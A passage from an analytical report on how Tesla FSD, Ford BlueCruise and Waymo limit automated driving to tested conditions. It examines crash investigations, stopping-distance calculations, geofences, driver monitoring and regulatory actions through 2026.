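| September 2022 | Owners who scored 80 or more | 160,000 |
| November 24, 2022 | Anyone in North America who had bought FSD | 400,000 by January 2023 |

The Safety Score restricted use according to the driver instead of the road. It was imperfect, because four of its five factors measured how someone drives, and supervising software that drives is a different skill. The conditions a system is validated for also include who uses it. The first wave of users were unusually careful drivers who knew that Tesla was scoring them, so a good record among them is weak evidence about owners who could not have scored 80.

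### The evidence Tesla gave for each step

The pause in October 2021 was a sensible precaution, but it could reveal only frequent faults. If 1,000 owners each drove 30 miles a day, they would cover 150,000 miles in five days, which is far too few to measure the rate of serious crashes.

Tesla had much more data by the time it dropped the score. On Tesla's January 2023 earnings call, Musk said that customers had driven about 100 million miles with FSD Beta outside highways, and that Tesla would not have released it "if the safety statistics were not excellent". That is an average of 250 miles for each of the 400,000 customers, many of whom had only just received it. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so the total was too small to show whether FSD Beta made fatal crashes rarer, though it was large enough to measure more common crashes.

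Tesla did not publish that measurement with its results. Its *Q4 and FY 2022 Update* has one chart of miles driven with FSD Beta and another of miles per accident, but the second compares Teslas "using Autopilot technology" with other Teslas and the US average, with no separate line for FSD Beta. Autopilot's record comes largely from freeways, so it cannot support a claim about city streets. It also has the gaps in crash detection that NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation. Any FSD figure would also measure the software and an alert driver together.

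Musk expected to make the safety case after FSD Beta's general release. Reuters' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America* (2022) reported that he hoped an update in 2023 would show regulators that the technology was much safer than the average human driver. A supervised system arguably does not have to meet that standard, but it does have to be safe with the people who will supervise it, and the general release had just changed that group.

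### Cameras alone, and software to check them

In mid-2021, a few months before it introduced the Safety Score, Tesla began to phase out radar. Its cars had used cameras and radar together, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Radar measures distance with radio waves, which are unaffected by sun glare and get through dust and fog better than light does. It also has weaknesses, including trouble picking out stopped vehicles, so keeping it might not have prevented the crashes described below. But without it, the car has no second kind of sensor to check the cameras against.

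Tesla's answer was a "degradation detection system", which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. For this monitor to prevent a crash, three things have to happen in order:

1. The software detects that glare, dust or fog has left the cameras unable to see far enough for the car's speed.
2. It alerts the driver while there is still room to stop.
3. The driver looks at the road, works out what FSD has missed, and brakes or steers.

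The first step is hard because the software has to judge the cameras' visibility from their own images. A washed-out image of a road with a car on it can look much like an image of an empty road. Tesla cannot solve this by making the monitor very sensitive, because drivers who get an alert every time the sun is low will learn to ignore the alerts.

A timely alert is useful even to a driver who is "fully attentive", as Tesla requires, because watching the road does not show the driver what the cameras can see. A driver who can plainly see the car ahead may assume that FSD has detected it too, and discover the mistake only when FSD fails to slow down.

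### NHTSA's findings of March 2026

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed this first stage on March 18, 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

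The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. In April 2025 Tesla told investors that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminated the effect of glare on the cameras. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had sent out the updated monitor or which cars had it.

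Tesla also reviewed the nine crashes to see whether the update would have helped, and concluded that it might have affected three of them. It did not claim any effect on the other six. "Affected" could mean only that an alert would have come sooner, so the three crashes might still have happened.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes for parts of the period. The same gap weakens Tesla's safety statistics, because a reliable crash rate depends on an accurate count of crashes.

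NHTSA's evidence is also limited because it started from crashes, and there is usually no crash to report when the monitor warns in time and the driver brakes. The nine failures show that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but not how often it does. To find out, someone would have to check Tesla's logs for every occasion when the cameras were impaired and count how often the alert came early enough.

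On the day it closed PE24031, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA extended its concerns to the updated monitor and added six more recent crashes to examine. The agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. As of early December 2026, EA26002 appears to be still open, and it has not led to a recall. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into FSD breaking traffic laws.

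### How early a warning has to come

Simple mechanics gives a minimum for the second step. A car travelling at speed *v*, whose driver takes time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers about 44 metres before braking. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes another 60 metres. The total is about 104 metres, or 3.6 seconds at the car's original speed. If the alert comes when the car is less than 104 metres from a stopped object, braking cannot prevent a collision.

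The minimum changes with the driver, the road and the object:

| Situation at 65 mph | Distance needed | Minimum warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped object, dry road, 1.5 seconds to react | 104 m | 3.6 s |
| The same, but 3 seconds to react | 147 m | 5.1 s |
| The same as the first, but a wet road (braking at 4 m/s²) | 149 m | 5.1 s |
| The same as the first, but the vehicle ahead is doing a steady 45 mph | 19 m gap | 2.1 s |

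A late warning can still reduce the harm. With 2.5 seconds' notice, the driver in the first row would hit the object at about 47 mph instead of 65, with roughly half the energy. With 1.5 seconds or less, the driver would not begin to brake before impact. NHTSA has not given the alert times in seconds, so the exact notice in each of the nine crashes is unknown. But an alert "immediately before" a crash is unlikely to leave the 3.6 seconds needed to stop, and a driver who has stopped paying attention would probably take longer than the assumed 1.5 seconds to react.

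The calculation also shows that the monitor has to react to poor visibility itself, because by the time FSD loses track of a particular car, it may already be too late. For example, if dust cuts the view to 60 metres, a car can stop within that distance only at about 45 mph or less. A car going 65 mph needs to slow down as soon as the view shortens, whether or not anything is ahead.

An alert about poor visibility helps only if a driver is there to brake. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Musk also plans to let hundreds of thousands of existing customers' cars drive themselves without supervision, according to TTNews. Without a driver,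 the software has to slow down or stop the car by itself when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

### What Tesla gained from wider access

Tesla's accounts show a direct financial gain from dropping the Safety Score. Customers had paid for FSD in advance, and Tesla could not count all of that money as revenue until it delivered the software. In the last quarter of 2022, it recognized $324 million of FSD revenue, equal to about 8% of that quarter's $3.9 billion operating income. Tesla attributes this revenue to the wide release of FSD Beta in the United States and Canada. It expected to recognize nearly $1 billion more from the same customers as it delivered further updates. Because these customers had already paid, the release improved Tesla's reported results more than its cash. But it also made FSD easier to sell, since new buyers no longer had to qualify.

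Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, now has a personal financial stake in the number of FSD users. In November 2025 shareholders approved a pay award for him with 77% in favour, excluding abstentions, according to figures in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). Meridian (2025) puts the value of the shares at about $141.5 billion on the day of the grant. Musk earns each of the award's 12 parts when Tesla reaches a target for its market value and a matching number of operational targets, one of which is 10 million active FSD subscriptions. He could earn some parts by meeting other operational targets instead, but the full award requires the FSD target. Basenor's *Elon's 2025 Tesla CEO Award* (2026), from a seller of Tesla accessories, puts active subscriptions at 1.28 million in early 2026, so the number would have to grow almost eightfold.

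The award came years after the removal of radar and of the Safety Score, so it cannot explain either, but it matters for decisions Tesla has yet to make. A monitor that interrupted FSD whenever the sun was low, or stopped drivers from using it in fog, would make the subscription less attractive. This is a reason to watch those decisions closely, but it is not evidence that money has influenced them.

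Tesla's widening of access partly fits Rasmussen's theory of gradual migration, because Tesla moved in steps and at least the last one brought in revenue. But in Rasmussen's account nobody sees the combined effect of the steps, whereas Tesla planned the expansion. Musk had said in the summer of 2022 that he hoped for a wide release by the end of the year.

### The Texas house crash: "engaged" does not mean "caused"

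On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had been using the car's automated driving system. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the pedal was still down after the impact (Emirates 24/7, *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*).

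Data from the car supported Tesla. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) found that the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Unlike the failures in glare and dust, the crash happened in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on July 1, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

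Both early accounts were true but incomplete, because FSD had been on and the driver had overridden it. A count of crashes with FSD "engaged" would include this one even though the software did not choose the speed, which makes it harder to judge Tesla by such counts. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that it believed involved driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths. The roles of the driver and the software have to be determined separately for each crash. In the Katy case, the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary findings do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

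The public often cannot see the kind of data that showed the driver in Katy had overridden the system. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, with details redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more from redacted federal records. Without the pedal positions, speeds and alert times, outsiders cannot tell whether a driver overrode the system or the system failed to see the road and gave no warning.

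## Ford BlueCruise: a system limited to mapped highways

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways that Ford has approved, though they must keep watching the road. Tesla used its owner's manual to tell drivers which roads its system was meant for, but Ford built the limit into its software, so hands-free mode doesn't work on other roads. The NTSB had urged six other carmakers to add this kind of limit in 2017, before Ford sold a Level 2 system. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode on approved highways ran into stopped vehicles, killing three people.

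### How the geofence works

The geofence applies to only one of BlueCruise's two modes. In hands-required mode, the car can steer itself at up to 113 mph on any road with suitable lanes and markings. Hands-free mode works only in what Ford calls Blue Zones, at up to 80 mph. These highways have entry and exit ramps, have been surveyed in detail by a mapping company, and have lanes and curves that meet Ford's criteria. *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech* (Hope, 2025) reports that BlueCruise operates on 97% of controlled-access highways. The geofence therefore does little to separate easy highways from difficult ones.

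NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the other conditions for hands-free mode. Before it starts, the driver must have an active subscription and be looking ahead with hands on the wheel, and the car must be in the middle of a lane with visible markings on both sides. Once it starts, the driver can let go, but the other conditions still apply. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to hands-required mode.

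BlueCruise probably also switches from hands-free to hands-required mode when the car leaves a Blue Zone. During one of the two fatal trips, it made this switch twice and prompted the driver to hold the wheel, which he did within two seconds. The NTSB does not explain what caused either switch. In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Ford what limits apply when a car enters a road outside the Blue Zones.

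Hands-required mode has no list of approved roads, so Ford's geofence would not stop a driver from using BlueCruise on a road like the one in the Key Largo crash. It would only require the driver to hold the wheel.

General Motors' Super Cruise also works only on mapped roads. GM launched it in 2017 on about 130,000 miles of divided freeway in the United States and Canada, which it had mapped with laser scanners. In 2022 it announced an expansion to about 400,000 miles, mostly by adding undivided highways, which involve a different kind of driving because they have oncoming traffic and often junctions. The company that sells a geofenced feature also decides which roads the geofence includes, so it can loosen the limit itself.

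### Two crashes on approved highways

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane. The Mach-E was going about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was nearly four times the Texas standard for intoxication, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight and had street lights, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Mach-E had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Mach-E's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

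Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both died. Roadworks had lowered the speed limit from 55 mph to 45, but the Mach-E was going 72. Its driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Two seconds before impact, the car's camera photographed her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

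In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

### Speed above the posted limit

The geofence did not account for the posted speed limit. The Mach-E had a separate feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set the feature to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. The Philadelphia car was going 27 mph over, so the NTSB inferred that the feature was off. Even if Ford had required the feature, the driver could have set it to allow 65 mph.

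Slowing from 72 to 65 mph would have made little difference. The NTSB calculated that the road's shape allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres). Like the calculation for Tesla's visibility alerts, the table is based on the assumption that the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road. The last column shows how long that driver could have looked away after the Elantra came into view and still stopped in time.

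| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 72 mph (actual speed) | 122 m | 1.2 s |
| 65 mph (20 mph over the limit) | 104 m | 1.9 s |
| 45 mph (the limit) | 59 m | 5.0 s |

The real margins were probably smaller, because a car ahead of the Mach-E swerved around the Elantra and may have hidden it for part of that time.

### Stopped vehicles at highway speed

Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above a certain speed. The NTSB gives the cutoff as 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives it as 62 mph. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and that it was concerned about how sudden, needless braking would affect surrounding traffic. The concern is reasonable, but traffic on an open highway often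 moves faster than 65 mph. The geofence therefore restricted hands-free driving to the roads where the cruise control was most likely to ignore a stopped car. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the cutoff.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system with no such cutoff, but it brakes only when it detects a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of 0, when braking requires a score of 5. Ford said it would not expect current systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

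Outside tests had not shown that these cars could brake automatically for stopped vehicles at highway speeds. When Ford built them, the US government's rating program tested this ability at up to 25 mph, and its European counterpart, Euro NCAP, at up to about 50 mph. A driver obeying a 70 mph limit in a Blue Zone was going about 20 mph faster than the fastest of these tests. Ford may have tested at higher speeds itself, but its statement to the NTSB gives little reason to think the system did well.

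Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, but neither driver in the crashes had done so.

### Glances that reset the timer

A camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds gets a warning, and if the driver ignores several more, the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

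In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road for 0.4 seconds or less, which was too short to recognize a stopped car but long enough to reset the timer, and the software classed him as attentive. He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

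In Philadelphia, the software classified the driver as attentive with high confidence because she was facing the windshield. Investigators later had a test driver look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, and the system recorded him as looking at the road. The camera detects which way a driver's eyes point, but it cannot detect an object between the steering wheel and the windshield.

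Euro NCAP's standard for a top rating is stricter. A car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds in any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would probably have triggered the 10-second rule, but another warning might not have changed his behavior, because he looked away again after both warnings he received. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy cites research in which drivers learned the pattern of such warnings and found time between them for other activities.

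### Why Ford allowed hands-free speeding

The NTSB quotes Ford's explanations only about braking and false alarms. It offers a rationale for the 20 mph tolerance in its own words, saying that the tolerance "allows drivers to accept responsibility for their speed choices". The agency rejects this as a safety strategy because drivers would have to understand the limits of automatic braking at night and at high speed.

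Tesla made a similar argument about roads, but the two companies limited drivers differently. Tesla capped Autopilot's speed on some roads but hardly restricted where drivers could use it. Ford restricted the roads and let drivers choose their speed, up to 80 mph. Each company had built a control that the other lacked, so both controls were technically feasible.

Some of the Philadelphia data support Ford. Nearly two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was available but not engaged, the driver was already going 77 mph and looking away from the road. She was therefore speeding and inattentive before she used BlueCruise, and someone that drunk might have crashed in any car. But Ford's software let her switch to hands-free mode at 78 mph, which made it easier to hold a phone.

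### The NTSB's findings and NHTSA's investigation

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash mainly to the driver's distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise, and partly to the car's failure to detect the Honda. For the Philadelphia crash, it first named the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with distraction, probably from a phone, and overreliance on the system. It listed the driver's speed as a contributing factor and faulted Ford for "inadequate integration" of its speed control with BlueCruise.

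The NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford on April 14, 2026, with two recommendations and asked for a response within 90 days:

- Keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities and the road.
- Improve driver monitoring so that it adds up short glances, recognizes when a driver is looking at a phone and gives warnings sooner.

Both recommendations cover only new vehicles, so Ford could adopt them in full and leave the cars already on the road unchanged.

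NHTSA, whose recall powers cover existing cars, opened an investigation in April 2024. In January 2025 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. By then it had found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise. Many owners of Fords with BlueCruise or a related hands-on system also reported having to brake hard because the cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle.

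In June 2025 NHTSA asked Ford to justify its speed cutoffs and explain what happens when a driver sets an unsafe speed or enters a construction zone. It also asked how many miles customers had driven with BlueCruise on, which it would need to calculate a crash rate. This request appears to be the latest published step in the investigation.

Crash counts alone cannot show whether Ford's geofence makes BlueCruise safer than Tesla's systems. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes under NHTSA's reporting order and Tesla reported 2,439. But Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically, while Ford's data programs were not designed to detect crashes. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

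### A gate holds only on what it measures

Ford's geofence worked as designed in both crashes, since each car was on a road where Ford allowed hands-free driving. The failures involved conditions that the geofence did not measure. In some cases the car had the information, but Ford had not made hands-free driving depend on it.

| Condition | What the car could measure | Effect on hands-free mode |
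|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Location, from GPS and a map | Unavailable outside Blue Zones |
| Posted speed limit | Signs and map data | None, unless the driver turned on a separate feature |
| Automatic emergency braking | Whether it was on | None |
| Driver's attention | Direction of gaze | Warnings after five seconds |
| Stopped vehicle ahead | Unreliable at high speed | Cruise control did not respond above 62 or 65 mph |
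| Driver's sobriety | Nothing | None |

Ford could change its software so that hands-free driving works only when the car is within the speed limit and emergency braking is on. Requiring attention is harder because the car monitors the driver's gaze, and a driver can look at the road without paying attention. Checking sobriety would require new technology in the car. Congress told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring such technology, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

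Better sensors would help the car detect stopped vehicles, but Ford could also limit hands-free mode to speeds below 62 mph. The cruise control would then at least be allowed to respond to a stopped vehicle whenever the mode was on. However, drivers would have to hold the wheel or travel more slowly than the traffic around them on many of the highways for which Ford sells the feature. The NTSB has asked the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems that include maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

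## Waymo's driverless taxis on freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a Level 4 taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. It owns its cars and picks their routes, whereas Tesla and Ford sell cars to customers who choose where to drive. When a Waymo car drives somewhere it can't handle, the company has sent it there. In California, the ODD is also part of a government permit, which the state can narrow.

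Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Over the next year, its cars repeatedly drove into roadworks that were closed to traffic, and the company twice stopped freeway rides nationwide.

### How California writes the ODD into a permit

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers to ride in them. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes the steps:

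1. The company applies to the DMV for a deployment permit and states the ODD for which it designed the cars.
2. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death.
3. The company sends the CPUC a Passenger Safety Plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and how they reach support staff. It can charge for driverless rides once the CPUC approves.
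4. To serve a larger area, the company has to get the DMV's approval for an amended ODD. If the change materially affects its Passenger Safety Plan, it also needs the CPUC to approve a new version.

Waymo's latest expansion took almost nine months to pass through both agencies. On November 21, 2025, the DMV authorized Waymo to operate in more of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, and to use a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo sent its revised plan to the CPUC in January 2026, and the CPUC approved it on August 14. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled Waymos could block streets and trolley tracks. CPUC staff replied that they could judge only the Passenger Safety Plan, because safe driving was the DMV's responsibility. For the same reason, they could not consider Waymo's recall of its freeway software that June.

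The ODD that the California DMV approved in March 2025 already included freeways, so the enlargement did not add them. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reproduces the text of that ODD, which covers "all roadway types and areas accessible for ride-hailing", all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. An earlier DMV permit had limited Waymo to parts of two counties, to roads with speed limits of 65 mph or less, and to weather no worse than rain and light fog.

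Because the ODD is so broad, Waymo sets most of the practical limits itself, and it reserves the right to restrict its cars by time, place or weather. The stated exclusions do not include roadworks, so the cars that later drove into roadworks were still on roads the permit allowed. The text also states that a car should bring itself to a safe state, usually by stopping, when it meets conditions outside its operating limits. The car can do this only if it recognizes those conditions.

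### What Waymo tested, and why it wanted freeways

Waymo took more than ten years to move from supervised to driverless freeway driving. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) reports that by 2013, when Waymo was still a Google project, its software could drive on freeways with an employee supervising. In January 2024, Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for its own staff. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) cites millions of earlier freeway miles in cars and heavy trucks with a specialist on board, along with simulation and structured tests.

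The public launch followed on November 12, 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites "millions of miles logged on freeways" carrying employees and guests as support for the launch. The announcement gives no crash rate and does not mention roadworks. Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues had already published a benchmark in August 2025. Their paper, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), gives separate crash rates for human drivers on freeways, for use in future assessments of driverless cars.

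Waymo had a strong commercial reason to offer freeway rides. Lee describes a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes by freeway, while a Waymo on ordinary streets took nearly 55. Few people would pay for the slower ride more than once, and Lee thought freeways would turn Waymo from a novelty into a serious rival to Uber and Lyft. Freeway service also put Waymo ahead of other driverless companies. At the time, Tesla still had a safety operator in every commercial car, and Lee knew of no public freeway rides from Amazon's Zoox.

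Waymo's launch announcement listed places where the company planned to expand, beginning with Austin and Atlanta, but gave no target number of rides. Its paid trips grew quickly, from more than 450,000 a week in January 2026 to more than half a million by November. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five metropolitan areas.

### Roadworks in Phoenix and the Bay Area

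*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes the April and May incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the November incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | On six occasions in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
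| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and later issued a recall |
| November 5 | Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame | The DMV barred driverless cars from freeways on November 11 |
| November 6 | A car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic | The same order |

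Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that can restrict the fleet, imposed the first two restrictions. After the Phoenix incidents, it limited freeway driving until Waymo had made "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of and response to freeway closures. The recall report does not state where the restriction applied or when it ended, but cars were driving on Bay Area freeways by May 18.

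The April measures failed to prevent the May incidents because they dealt with a different part of the problem. In Phoenix, crews had planned the closures in advance, so Waymo could reduce the risk by tracking them better and routing cars elsewhere. In the Bay Area, the fault lay in how the software drove once it reached the cones. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Better information about closures doesn't stop a car from steering between cones to avoid another hazard. The software had also missed the closure signs in April, a warning that it might not recognize roadworks without help.

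This time the committee kept the restriction in place until Waymo could find and address the causes. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more data, and decided on a recall a week later. Recall 26E035 covered all 3,871 driving systems able to drive on freeways without a human. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be inside one. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

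According to the recall report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo first drove on freeways without paying passengers.

### California's freeway bar

The recall did not solve the problem. On November 5, three cars entered a closure of the kind the new software was supposed to recognize. In the Interstate 280 incident, patrol cars were running a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to slow everyone behind them, and one officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo. The recall software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the fix, as described, would not have applied to a traffic break on an open freeway.

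The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order changed Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin), where the DMV has no authority. The company said the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Service on city streets was unaffected. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway service.

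To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reported the pause on November 20, when it was still in force. Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have announced a return date by early December.

### Could testing have found the fault?

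Waymo had tested its cars on freeways for more than a decade before the launch, including almost two years of driverless trips for staff. The launch therefore looks more like a case of incomplete testing than of use beyond tested conditions. But roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, and engineers can set out cones and closure signs on a test track. Closures vary a great deal, though, and the software may handle most layouts well but fail on a few.

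Total mileage is a poor guide to this kind of fault, because a car could drive a million miles of open freeway and encounter few closures. The chance of finding the fault depends on how many different closures the cars encounter. Suppose the software mishandles one closure in a hundred. Testers who send it through 50 different closures have a 61% chance of seeing no failure (0.99 to the power of 50). After 300 closures, the chance falls to about 5%. Cars in public service encounter new closures quickly, since Waymo offered freeway rides 24 hours a day and crews often close lanes at night.

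Testing with a specialist at the wheel can also miss failures in roadworks, because the specialist may take over before the software fails. According to Waymo's ODD statement, trained drivers "are more likely to take over in atypical traffic conditions". Engineers can simulate what the car would have done next, but the road test doesn't show it. This also matters for Waymo's return to freeways, because California has barred it from driverless testing there and it is now testing with specialists.

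The incidents came in batches, with five in one day, then seven, then three. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas human drivers misread cones in different ways. If the seven Bay Area cars met the same closure, their incidents are closer to one failure repeated seven times than to seven independent failures. The fault would then be less frequent than the raw count suggests, but more dangerous for any crew working behind the cones, since one car after another may drive in.

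The gap in testing is a much weaker excuse after April, because Waymo then knew that its cars could miss a closed road. Each return to the freeway depended on Waymo's evidence that the fix worked, but the recall report lists the software changes without any test results for them. Waymo was also adding freeway markets. At the end of April, it was still testing in Austin with specialists and had no date for public freeway rides, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). By November it was offering them there. Given the November incidents, it is fair to conclude that Waymo expanded freeway service before showing that its cars could handle roadworks.

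### Fewer injury crashes, measured on city streets

Waymo's best defence is its crash record. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. Waymo takes the human rate from police records, raises it to account for unreported injury crashes, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

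An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

Neither figure shows how safe Waymo is on freeways. Waymo does not report freeway crashes separately because it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and its human benchmark leaves freeways out. If the 271.3 million miles include some freeway driving, the comparison slightly favors Waymo, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. The breakdown by type of crash also suggests caution about applying the 82% to freeways:

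| Injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The first three rows account for 531 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, but those types of crash are rare on freeways. Waymo's advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways, although the rear-end count includes crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo. The large reductions in single-vehicle and side-by-side crashes are a reason to expect some benefit on freeways too.

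A crash rate also leaves out near misses. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone does not raise the rate, so Waymo can have both an excellent injury record and a serious problem with construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studied automated vehicles at MIT, raised a further difficulty with Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may be weak evidence about the current system.

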